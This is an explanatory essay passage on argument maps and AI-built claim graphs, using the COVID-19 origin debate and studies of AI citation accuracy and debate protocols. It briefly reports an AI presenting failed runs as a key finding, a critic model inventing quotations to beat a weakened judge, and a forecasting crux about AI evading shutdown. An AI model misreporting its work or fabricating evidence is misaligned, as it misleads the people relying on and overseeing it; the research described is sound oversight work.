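Alexander first objects that real arguments do not have the shape a map gives them. A map might have an arrow from "lockdowns hurt the economy" to "lockdowns are bad". But the conclusion does not follow until someone has estimated the size of that harm, added the other harms, compared the total with the benefits of a specific lockdown, and decided how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Even then, a critic who cares about civil rights may say that the calculation misses the point. Adding more circles helps a little, but Alexander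 thinks people soon find themselves struggling with the format. He also thinks a claim such as "this lockdown is a bad idea" should have a probability, and that drawing it as the conclusion of a logical proof hides this.

Joyce answers that a good map gives each of those questions its own entry, with its own evidence and objections, and that a map of a complicated dispute ought to be complicated. BARD also shows that a diagram can include probabilities and that people can learn to use one in a few hours. The objection is therefore strong against simple trees of pros and cons but much weaker against maps with weights. Somebody has to supply those weights, though, and without them the reader of a map with 5,862 entries has to work out which few dozen matter.

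Maps can also encourage bad arguing if judges use them to keep score. A reader of Astral Codex Ten remembers school debates in which judges checked whether each side had broken at least one link in every opposing argument. The winning strategy was usually a Gish gallop, which meant making many arguments in the hope that the other team would forget to answer one. A judge who counted unanswered claims in a claim graph would reward the same behaviour.

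Alexander accepts that maps might help people with poor working memory, but thinks they complicate things for everyone else. His own account of the COVID-19 debate is evidence against this, because Miller's memory for the details of studies gave him a large advantage over Wilf, even though Wilf is a quick thinker. Another of Astral Codex Ten's readers, who has moderated debates, finds that shared notes let people leave a point for later without worrying that it will get lost. People also find it easier to concede something small when they can see how much of the disagreement remains.

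### Whether disputes turn on facts

Many of these projects try to find the false fact or the fallacy on which an argument depends. Alexander replies that there usually isn't one. Most people, if forced to, will drop a false claim and keep arguing on other grounds. He gives the example of a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest it came to an answer was that some people trust a theoretical argument that AI will improve explosively, while others trust the general rule that things rarely change very fast. Neither group had made a factual mistake.

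The tribe experiment supports him. Analysts using Heuer's method knew which evidence was useful but still could not turn it into accurate probabilities. Rootclaim's response to the COVID-19 debate also fits his view, because it lost many of the factual exchanges and did not become less confident.

But he overstates the point. The debate changed Alexander's own mind, and much of it was about factual questions, such as whether any of the 92 early patients had the disease and whether software had created Deigin's "intermediate" viruses. A map would have been a good place to record what the two sides established about each question.

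The best reply to his example about AI comes from another reader of Astral Codex Ten, who noted that people had argued about the subject for years, yet experts still needed a panel to work out why they disagreed. If mapping arguments had been a habit, they might have found out sooner and noticed any other cruxes the panel overlooked. Mazur's small science courts narrowed disagreements in a similar way. Finding the crux can save people from arguing about everything else, though it does not settle the dispute.

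### Who would use it

Alexander's third objection is that these projects can't attract users. An app for arguing is useless until it has enough users for anyone who wants an argument to find a willing opponent quickly. Few people want one, though they like attacking their enemies online and sometimes end up in a debate by accident. Even Alexander, who argues for a living, says he likes writing that he is right and gets frustrated when people disagree.

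The record mostly supports his view. The intelligence agency's trial failed because its volunteers left. BARD paid the participants in its trial and put them in teams to make it more sociable, but about half still dropped out. The science court had trouble getting the side that was winning politically to take part.

Joyce agrees that people fighting on social media will not use argument maps, but says the maps are meant for people who have to decide something and don't yet know what they think, such as a city councillor with a vote the next day. Joyce compares the two sides to lawyers in a trial, where the transcript is mainly for other people. This is a good answer, and it gives the maps an easier standard to meet, because a reference work needs far fewer contributors than readers. Wikipedia works this way. A councillor with one evening to spare may still prefer a two-page summary, so the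 Library also turns its maps into reports and other formats.

### Two thousand years of arguing

Finally, Alexander says that nothing like this has ever caught on, whereas dating apps had matchmakers and newspaper advertisements before them. The closest precedent he can think of is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, but it depends on its members' attitudes rather than on a new way of setting out arguments.

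Joyce says that structured argument has worked all along, and cites Plato's dialogues and Thomas Aquinas, whose *Summa Theologica* sets out objections and replies to them in order. These examples show that people have long found the form useful for thinking, but not that it settles disputes, since philosophers still disagree about most of what Plato discussed.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested better examples of changes to the mechanics of arguing. Courts have strict rules about what each side may argue and when, and they reach verdicts. Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches corrections to misleading posts, publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. Both are real improvements, but neither needed the public to spend hours entering claims into a diagram. A defendant has to appear in court, and Community Notes takes only a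 few seconds of a person's time.

### Which failures cheaper labour could fix

Some of these methods failed at least partly because they took too much work. The Diablo Canyon map is the clearest case. Training people to use the methods also took work. A BARD researcher quoted in Monash Lens' *Bayesian networks research helping intelligence analysts get it right* says the biggest constraint on wider use of the software is that non-technical people find it difficult. AI could do much of the extraction and operate the software for these users. Joyce says the Library now uses automated tools to build maps ten times as large.

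Checking is harder to speed up. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 5,862 entries, checking them all would take about 490 hours. A map ten times the size would take about 4,900 hours, more than half the time the researchers spent on the original. People would have to check a sample, or only the entries that affect the conclusion.

Cheaper labour would not fix a faulty method. An AI that filled in Heuer's table in a second would still discard the evidence in favour of each explanation. Better arithmetic, which has long been available, would correct that. Speed also would not settle how much weight to give a piece of evidence when no data exist to measure that weight.

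The lack of users is also partly due to the labour involved. In the intelligence agency's abandoned trial, the systems with longer training lost more people during that training, so an AI that made it unnecessary might have kept some of them. An AI could also build a map from what the two sides have already published, without their participation, but the map would then lack their criticism. Mazur's scientists improved their list of claims only after their opponents had criticised it. A map that neither side helped to make may misstate what they believe, and both would have an easy reason to reject it.

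## Building a structured analysis with AI

The Diablo Canyon map took people thousands of hours of reading and sorting, and AI can now do much of that work. Sourbut and Jacobson think serious investigations are usually limited by time and diligence, and only rarely by a lack of brilliant ideas. A claim graph built by AI is still only as good as its entries, so the AI's accuracy at each step matters a great deal.

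### Three layers

Oliver Sourbut and Ben Goldhaber have proposed a design that they call a full epistemic stack. "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and a stack is a set of software layers in which each builds on the one below. The layers are:

1. **Ingestion.** AI searches for sources, extracts the claims in each one, and records who made them, when, and on what data. It also identifies claims that several sources make in different words.
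2. **Structure.** AI records which claims people offer as support for others, which claims conflict, and which ones concern a different part of the question. It keeps similar claims apart if they have different conditions or degrees of certainty.
3. **Assessment.** Someone decides what to believe, or what to investigate next. AI can help by finding cruxes, missing sources, and evidence that people have wrongly treated as independent.

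Sourbut and Goldhaber leave judgments of trust to the last layer, where each user makes their own. They argue that people weigh evidence differently, for good reasons and bad ones, and that systems with a fixed probability for every claim are too rigid to be widely adopted. People who disagree about where COVID-19 came from can agree more easily about what each side has argued, so both sides can use a record of the arguments. A reader who stops trusting a source can also change her own estimate without anyone rebuilding the graph.

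The lower layers still involve some judgment, because someone has to decide where to search, whether two claims are the same, and whether one supports the other. Van Treuren similarly complained that intuition enters Bayesian calculations through the choice of evidence. But the decisions in the lower layers are smaller than the final verdict and easier to check. Wilf and Miller could probably agree on whether a given paper contains a given claim.

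### One claim in all three layers

Take the claim that early COVID-19 cases clustered at the Huanan market. Suppose an AI is reading Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2024 debate and finds Miller's point that about half of the first 40 patients had a link to the market. It creates an entry with this source record:

- **Speaker:** Peter Miller
- **Occasion:** the 2024 debate with Saar Wilf
- **Found in:** Astral Codex Ten's account, with the exact passage attached
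- **Underlying data:** records of early patients in Wuhan
- **Status:** second-hand, because nobody has attached the patient records yet

The AI then finds Wilf's reply that the other half had no known link to the market. Miller used the proportion to argue for the market and Wilf used the same proportion to argue against it, so the AI merges the two claims into one entry and keeps both men's names and wording. It has to keep the word "known", because shortening Wilf's claim to "no link" would turn a statement about the records into a statement about the patients, some of whom may have had contacts that nobody wrote down.

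In the structure layer, the AI links this entry to others:

| Entry | Source | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A. About half of the first 40 patients had a known link to the market | Miller and Wilf (merged) | Supports the cluster |
| B. The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors there | Miller | Supports the cluster |
| C. The locations of early cases point to the market | Worobey and colleagues, 2022 | Supports the cluster |
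| D. Doctors were looking for market patients and would have missed others | Wilf | Opposes the cluster by weakening A, B and C |

Entry D is compatible with A, B and C, but it gives a reason to think that they make the cluster look stronger than it was. The AI also marks those three as sharing underlying data, since they all depend on which patients the doctors found. If Wilf is right about the doctors, all three become weaker evidence.

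Two readers, Maya and Tom, now use the graph to compare a market origin with a laboratory leak. Both think the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced, so they start with odds of 1 to 1. Maya thinks the doctors' search was fair and that a leaked virus was unlikely to surface first at this market. She judges the cluster to be 50 times more probable if the virus came from the market's animals, which gives a probability of 50/51, or 98%. Tom thinks D is a serious problem and that a crowded market is a natural place for a leaked virus to spread. He gives the whole cluster a factor of 3, so his probability is 3/4, or 75%. (All these numbers are invented.)

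Without the mark for shared data, Tom might have given A, B and C a factor of 3 each and multiplied them. His odds would then have been 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, almost the same as Maya's, even though he finds the evidence much less convincing. Maya and Tom can see from the graph that they accept the same patient counts and disagree about D and about how a leaked virus would have spread, though the graph cannot show which of them is right.

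### Whether sources support the claims attached to them

A source record is useful only if the source exists and contains the claim. AI can get either wrong, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems. A program can easily find a dead link, but somebody has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

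In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research a set of 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each sentence to its citation and fetched the page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences, depending on the model. A reader who clicks on a few citations will usually find working pages about the right subject, and could easily trust the report too much as a result.

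The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all 14 models and may do better, but newer models have not always scored higher on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use tools such as search. The table shows the share of sentences that the cited page supported.

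| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The researchers think that models confuse their sources as the material piles up. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant after 150 uses, which fits this explanation. The scoring could also account for some of the fall. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. The judge also failed any sentence it was uncertain about.

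Other tests have given better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that the share of citations supporting their claims on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on user requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so stricter scoring probably explains part of the gap between their results and the benchmark's own.

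Building a claim graph can avoid part of this problem. The AI can read one source, store each claim with the passage it came from, and start afresh with the next source, rather than write one long report from 150 searches. If confusion between sources is the main cause of the errors, accuracy should stay closer to the level in the table's first row, though about one sentence in five lacked support even there.

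### Turning papers into claim graphs

A system by Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, in *Plato’s Cave*, does most of this work for scientific papers. It goes roughly like this:

1. A model reads a paper and extracts up to 16 short passages. It gives each one a role, such as hypothesis, evidence, method, limitation or conclusion.
2. The model links the passages to show which ones depend on which.
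3. A program checks the format. Every role must be on the approved list, every link must lead to a real entry, and no chain of links may loop back to its start. If the graph fails, the model gets a list of the errors and tries again.
4. Other models search the web and score each passage on six qualities, including the credibility of its sources and the strength of its evidence.
5. The system combines these scores into one score for the paper. A weak passage lowers the scores of everything that depends on it.

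The researchers ran it on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology, making eight graphs of each. Only 22 of the 832 graphs (2.6%) failed the format check, mostly because the model had invented a role or linked to a nonexistent entry. This is a good result, but the check covers only format, so a graph could pass with every link pointing to the wrong claim.

The researchers tested the final scores against rough human ratings of each paper as good, neutral or bad. Given one good paper and one bad paper, the system scored the good one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had tuned the system on the same 104 papers, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They also had no ratings of individual passages or links, so the experiment cannot show how often the model extracted claims correctly or got links right. The system could rank papers fairly well from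 the credibility of their sources alone, even with a poor map of their arguments.

The system is at least cheap. A typical paper took 65 minutes and cost about $0.15, so the 5,000 sources behind the Diablo Canyon map would cost about $750. (The result would be cruder than the Society Library's map.)

It also gives each paper a single score, which is the kind of built-in judgment that Sourbut and Goldhaber want to leave to the user. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues let users inspect the scores behind that single score, which makes it easier to reject. Someone who wanted only the graph could stop after the third step.

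AI can also map an argument while it is happening. In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), a person discusses a topic with several AI models while another model lists points of agreement, open questions, and claims with their supporting reasons. The 12 people who tried it found the argument map easy to follow, although one preferred the other summaries. Their answers are about how usable the map was, and an inaccurate map can be easy to follow too. People who have just been in a discussion may not notice what the map leaves out.

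### Recognising support and contradiction

Links in a claim graph are harder to test than citations, because a page can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, a sentence failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the judge unsure. Grouping these cases together is reasonable for checking citations, but a claim graph needs to distinguish them. A study that looked for early infections and found none is evidence against early spread, while a study that did not look is not evidence either way.

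Researchers have built tests that make this distinction. SciFact, from 2020, pairs scientific claims with summaries of papers that support them, refute them or do not contain enough information to do either. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues object that such tests treat each claim separately and leave out the argument connecting it to the rest of the paper.

A score on such a test also depends on the people who labeled its examples. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of fact-checking models on 14 benchmarks, which found that ambiguous labels substantially affected how the models ranked. They also cite a 2024 result in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored about 80% at deciding whether a source supported a claim. Current models are far more capable and would probably score higher, but better models cannot remove disagreements between the people who label the examples.

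People would label many of the links in the COVID-19 dispute differently. For example, Wilf and Miller disagreed about the link between the Xinfadi outbreak and the case for the Huanan market. An AI can record that Wilf offers the outbreak as evidence against the market and that Miller rejects the comparison, and it should not have to choose between them. A reader can check both statements against what the two men said. A fair test of linking would therefore be whether each side recognises its own argument in the graph.

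### Picking out what matters

A graph with thousands of correct entries is of little use to someone who cannot tell which ones to read. Identifying the entries worth reading is part of assessment, and AI still seems weak at it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested AI models on tasks from its own work, grading the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models struggled to identify the key findings. They also tended to stick with their first attempt and to recycle existing ideas.

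*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of this going wrong in the previous round, in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the 22% figure against the data would not have caught the mistake, because the figure was correct but its interpretation was wrong.

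A good claim graph would make this mistake easier to catch. It would link the finding to the assumption that the models had enough room to answer, and a reviewer could look up the limit on answer length. But someone would have to think to include that assumption, and GPT-6 Astra evidently did not include it.

Epoch's results are relevant because choosing a study's key findings is much like choosing the cruxes of a dispute. However, its tasks did not include building a claim graph, and its employees graded the work by their own standard. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those requiring judgment. For one basic kind of chart, Fable 5.1 was good enough that Epoch now partly automates the work. These findings suggest that AI could do most of the ingestion, which has fairly clear rules, while people stay more closely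 involved in assessment.

### How errors build up

Each layer uses the output of the one before, so a small error rate at each step can become a large one by the end. Suppose that AI extracts 95% of claims correctly and gets 90% of links right. A conclusion that rests on a chain of four claims joined by three links is free of errors only if all seven are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

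0.95⁴ × 0.90³ ≈ 0.59

About two in five chains would therefore contain a mistake. If each claim were only as accurate as the best citations in Onweller and colleagues' test (77%), the chance that all four were right would be about 35%, even with perfect links.

This does not mean that 41% of conclusions would be false. Many mistakes are harmless, such as a slightly wrong date, and a conclusion with several separate lines of support can still hold if one fails. But some mistakes affect many conclusions at once. If the AI failed to mark A, B and C as sharing data, every reader who relied on the graph might count the same evidence three times.

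Errors are also hard to trace after several steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies this problem in systems where one AI agent plans the research, others write one-page notes, and another turns the notes into a report. People compare a sentence in the report with everything the writing agent received. If the notes support the sentence but the original source does not, the error happened before the writing began. Their instructions include a warning that each note numbers its references separately, so the third source in one note may differ from the third source in another. A claim graph can prevent that confusion by giving every source one permanent label, and it should keep the source passage for each claim so people can find the step that went wrong.

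### Which checks reduce errors

The easiest check to run is an ordinary program that enforces rules. It can test whether a link works, whether a quotation appears on the page, and whether every entry has a source. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues do not report how many graphs were valid before the model corrected them, so it is unclear how much their format check helped. Turkstra and colleagues had a model chair discussions, and when it did not follow the rules about whose turn it was, they wrote some of the rules into the software.

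A second model can check things that a program cannot, such as whether a passage supports a claim. In the earlier example, if the checker caught 80% of the errors and introduced none, the chance of an error-free chain would rise from 59% to about 90%. If it shared most of the first model's blind spots and caught only 30%, the chance would be about 70%.

The best evidence that a second model helps comes from experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in which a capable critic helped judges that checked what it said. Citations are easier to check than answers to contested questions, because the judge can open the source. Onweller and colleagues used an AI judge in this way, but only to count the bad citations, so their experiment does not show how much the reports would have improved if the models had corrected those citations.

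The second model should also be different from the first. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model may overrate its own claim graph. Different models can still make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar texts.

An adversarial reviewer is rewarded for finding errors, so it has a reason to search harder than a neutral one. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that kept another model from learning to fool its judge, but when the judge was weakened, the critic began to invent quotations. A claim graph can guard against invented quotations by requiring a reviewer to quote the passage it objects to and having a program confirm that the quotation is real. A reviewer could still quote a genuine passage misleadingly, so whoever wrote the entry should be able to reply.

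People can check a random sample. If they find no errors in 100 entries, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, because at a 3% rate the chance of finding none would be only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At five minutes an entry, this takes a little over eight hours, a small fraction of the time needed to check the whole Diablo Canyon map. The map could still contain up to about 176 errors. Sampling does not correct them, but it shows whether a batch is bad enough to redo. People should also check every entry that would change the conclusion if it were wrong, since a random sample will probably miss most of them.

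None of these checks can find a source that the AI never collected, but comparing two separate searches can give an estimate of how many are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some, then catching more and counting how many are marked. Suppose the first search finds 80 relevant sources and the second finds 60, of which 48 were also in the first. The second search found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it found the same share of all relevant sources, there are about 60/0.6 = 100 in total. The two searches together found 92, so about eight are missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy sources, which is likely with two copies of one model. Having people from each side of the dispute do one of the searches would give a better estimate, and they would probably also find sources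 the AI had missed.

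## Holding a debate on top of a shared analysis

Wilf and Miller spent much of their debate disagreeing about what particular studies had found. If they had started from a claim graph that both had checked, they could have spent more of that time on what the findings meant. Sourbut and Jacobson suggest, half-jokingly, that analyses other people can reuse might even "solve debate".

### How the debate would run

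Nobody seems to have published complete rules for such a debate. The steps below are a reconstruction that combines several partial proposals:

1. An AI drafts the claim graph, and each side adds whatever it thinks is missing. An entry that neither side challenges by a deadline counts as agreed, as in the science court plan of 1976.
2. Each side marks the claims and links it disputes, and gives its own estimate for each one with a reason. Denying that half of the first 40 patients had a link to the market is a dispute about a claim. Accepting the figure but denying that it favours the market is a dispute about a link.
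3. A program works out which disagreements change the final answer most.
4. The debaters argue only about those, in writing and under word limits, much as Rootclaim's current terms require. They support each factual claim with something the judge can check, such as a paper or a piece of code she can run. This rule comes from a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.
5. The judge enters her estimate for each crux in the graph, with her reasons, and notes any crux that the argument left open. The program then recalculates the answer.

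The last step would let the next pair of debaters build on earlier findings. Anyone who wants to use one of Stansifer's findings in the COVID-19 debate must first find it in his long written decision. Sourbut and Jacobson also want tools that separate what a debate settled from what it only appeared to settle. A judge who has to record a conclusion on each crux separately would find it harder to blur the two.

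### Finding the crux by swapping estimates

Suppose Ana thinks COVID-19 had a natural origin and Ben thinks it leaked from a laboratory. They agree on which four things to take into account but disagree about what number to give each one. The numbers in the table are invented, and those above 1 favour natural origin.

| | Ana | Ben | Ana's probability of natural origin with Ben's number | Ben's probability with Ana's number |
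|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 10 | 5 | 95% | 4% |
| Outbreak began in Wuhan | 1/10 | 1/50 | 89% | 9% |
| Cluster at the market | 200 | 4 | 44% | 50% |
| Furin cleavage site | 1/5 | 1/20 | 91% | 7% |

Ana's odds are 10 × 1/10 × 200 × 1/5 = 40 to 1, or 98%. Ben's are 5 × 1/50 × 4 × 1/20 = 0.02, or about 2%. The program replaces Ana's numbers with Ben's one at a time and recalculates. With his number for the cluster, her odds become 10 × 1/10 × 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, and her probability falls to 44%. Every other swap leaves her at about 89% or higher. Ben's probability also changes most when the program swaps in her number for the cluster, so they should debate the cluster first.

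They can then do the same thing one level down. Ana's factor of 200 comes from her estimates that a natural outbreak had a 20% chance of first appearing at this market and a leaked virus had a 0.1% chance. Ben's estimates are 4% and 1%. Replacing Ana's estimate for a natural outbreak with Ben's changes the factor fivefold, while replacing her estimate for a leaked virus changes it tenfold. They therefore disagree most about how likely a leaked virus was to appear first at this market. Recursive debate also follows one path down through an argument, but there the opponent chooses the path.

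In an example this simple, people could find the crux by looking for the row where the two numbers differ by the largest ratio. A program becomes useful when one claim affects several others. If doctors overlooked patients with no link to the market, that changes both the strength of the cluster and the likely date of the first infection. The program should also test disagreements in pairs. Ana might have two separate reasons for ruling out earlier cases, either of which would be enough, so her conclusion would change only if she gave up both, and then it would change a lot. With 30 disputed entries there are 435 pairs, which a computer can easily test.

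The method does badly when a disagreement consists of many small differences, because none of them is a crux. Ana's and Ben's odds differ by a factor of 2,000. If that came from 20 equal disagreements, each would be a factor of about 1.5, and a single swap would take Ana only from 97.6% to 96.5%.

### Cruxes in a dispute about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to the first three steps, without a claim graph. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find tests that both sides accept. The 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, and their median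 estimate was 0.1%. The other eleven, who included AI safety researchers, had a median estimate of 25%.

The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks on the project in April and May 2023. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all questions that events would answer by 2030, and made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. By the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. Some of that small convergence was unrelated to the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

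The strongest crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows how resolving this question would affect the disagreement between participants Blake and Yael (both aliases), the median pair on this measure.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
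| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding, and Yael thought 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. Their figure probably differs because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best crux would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement, mainly if the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried. A positive finding would widen the gap.

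We should expect small numbers here because Yael's forecast already allows for both possible findings. By Yael's own probabilities, the average forecast afterwards is the same 22.9% as now, and the same is true for Blake. The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly argues that if a single question could remove much of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Ana and Ben's swap avoids this limit because it measures what would happen if one of them were persuaded, regardless of how likely that is. Organisers should look at both numbers, since a swap can identify a large disagreement that no argument or evidence will shift.

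The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If well-known AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. A program looking for cruxes might therefore identify the future opinions of people each side trusts, which gives the debaters little to argue about.

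Changing the main question narrowed the gap far more than any crux did. When the researchers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was evidently about how soon things might go wrong and how completely. The rest seemed to come from general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In a claim graph, an outlook like that would appear as a slightly different number on dozens of links, and swapping works worst in that case.

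The origin of COVID-19 may be a more promising subject. Much of the evidence already exists, so debaters would not have to wait until 2030 to resolve a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested their cruxes one at a time, and several together might have explained more. Even so, capable people spent weeks looking for cruxes, and the ones they found explained little of their disagreement.

### An AI-assisted test of minority salience

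A study published in June 2026 had a better outcome. Minority salience is the tendency to overestimate the share of faces in a display that belong to an ethnic minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that group is also a minority where they live. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract and organise each side's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments to test them. Their co-authors included Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and the psychologist Cory Clark.

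People then refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered them. The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the same group was a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

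This is the most direct evidence that AI can help opponents turn a dispute into something they can settle, but it is weak evidence for debate. New data brought the two sides together. The AI helped them decide what data to collect, and nobody had to judge an argument about existing evidence. The study also had no comparison group, as Mellers and colleagues point out, so the researchers might have done just as well without AI. People arguing about COVID-19 cannot rerun the outbreak, although they could commission research on smaller points, such as how long antibodies last. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) proposes a larger role for AI, in which AI agents represent rival theories and a program chooses experiments to distinguish between the theories. It tested this approach in a simulation.

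Such convergence is far from guaranteed. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. No one thought the results had favoured their opponent. Most rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 said they would do it again. These scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample leaves out people whose collaborations collapsed. Tetlock and Clark are also leading supporters of the method.

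The scholars said that agreeing on methods took a long time, so the first step of a debate from a shared record may also be slow. They recommended an arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement, made before the work begins, that serves "almost as a contract". This advice would carry over fairly easily to a debate, where the two sides could write down what each would accept as settling a crux.

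Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) says that these projects rarely reach a decisive conclusion and suggests that AI could help to declare a winner. But a side that rejects its opponent's interpretation can reject an AI's too. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, points out that when every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the experiment may test something peripheral to all of them. Debaters could likewise agree to argue about points that neither side considers important. Calculating how much each point changes the answer would reveal this.

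### What would improve and what would get worse

A shared graph would probably help most with unequal preparation. Miller knew that software had filled gaps in the virus samples that Deigin relied on. If this had been in the graph beside the samples, Deigin could have read it before building an argument on them. But Miller would have had a reason to withhold it until the debate, so the rules would have to exclude evidence that a side could have entered before the deadline but did not. A debater who understood the software would still have an advantage in explaining why it mattered.

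Having to give a reason for each estimate should discourage extreme numbers, but the search for cruxes gives debaters a new motive to exaggerate. If Ben changed his number for the furin site from 1/20 to 1/20,000, his disagreement with Ana there would grow from a factor of 4 to a factor of 4,000. That would make it larger than their disagreement about the market cluster, so the debate would open on the subject he most wanted to discuss. To prevent this, the program could rank disagreements by how much they change the judge's provisional answer, using only estimates within a range she finds plausible.

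Obfuscated arguments, which have an untraceable flaw, would remain a problem. Breaking an argument into entries lets debaters put a probability on each one, as prover-estimator debate requires. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate with progress on obfuscated arguments. A graph that people reuse would also keep a record of failed attempts to find a flaw. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument is flawed, and each independent search has a 50% chance of finding a flaw if one exists. After five searches find nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to 3%. But if the argument is obfuscated, each search might have only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and five failed searches would lower the chance that the argument is flawed only to 49%.

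A biased judge could be as unfair with a graph as without one, by giving every entry from the side she dislikes a little less weight, but other people could at least see where she had done it. The graph might also draw her attention to better reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied how judges decided debates about short mystery stories. Judges who relied mainly on an inconsistency were right in all nine cases, while those who relied on who had the opportunity were right 41% of the time. A graph with "contradicts" links would make inconsistencies easier to spot. However, the study is weak evidence that focusing on inconsistencies makes judges more accurate, because accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% between stories, and judges may have found inconsistencies mainly in the easy ones.

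The most serious new danger is a fight over who builds the graph. Whoever drafts it decides whether three related findings become one entry or three, and which questions count as separate. A side could also adapt the Gish gallop, flooding the graph with entries so that the opponent misses some before the deadline and those count as agreed. Limiting the number of entries would help, and so would having each side draft its own graph from the same sources. A program could compare the two drafts, and their differences would become the first disputes.

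A shared graph can also contain errors that neither side notices. In an ordinary debate, each side can attack errors in the other's notes, but when both use the same notes, they may never discuss an error in them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well language models could reconstruct the links between arguments in existing debates. For debates based on the jury drama *12 Angry Men*, the best method found roughly 63% of the real links, and only about 56% of the links it proposed were correct. It did better on the act with the fewest arguments. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the judge should still check a random sample of the agreed entries.

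### An experiment that would test the idea

No published experiment appears to have given judges a claim graph, either with a transcript or instead of one. Some have come close, including one in which Elasky and colleagues varied how much of a debate the judge saw. On their logic puzzles, even models that could rarely solve a puzzle alone were good at checking solutions when the transcript contained something definite to check. The form in which a judge receives an argument therefore seems to matter.

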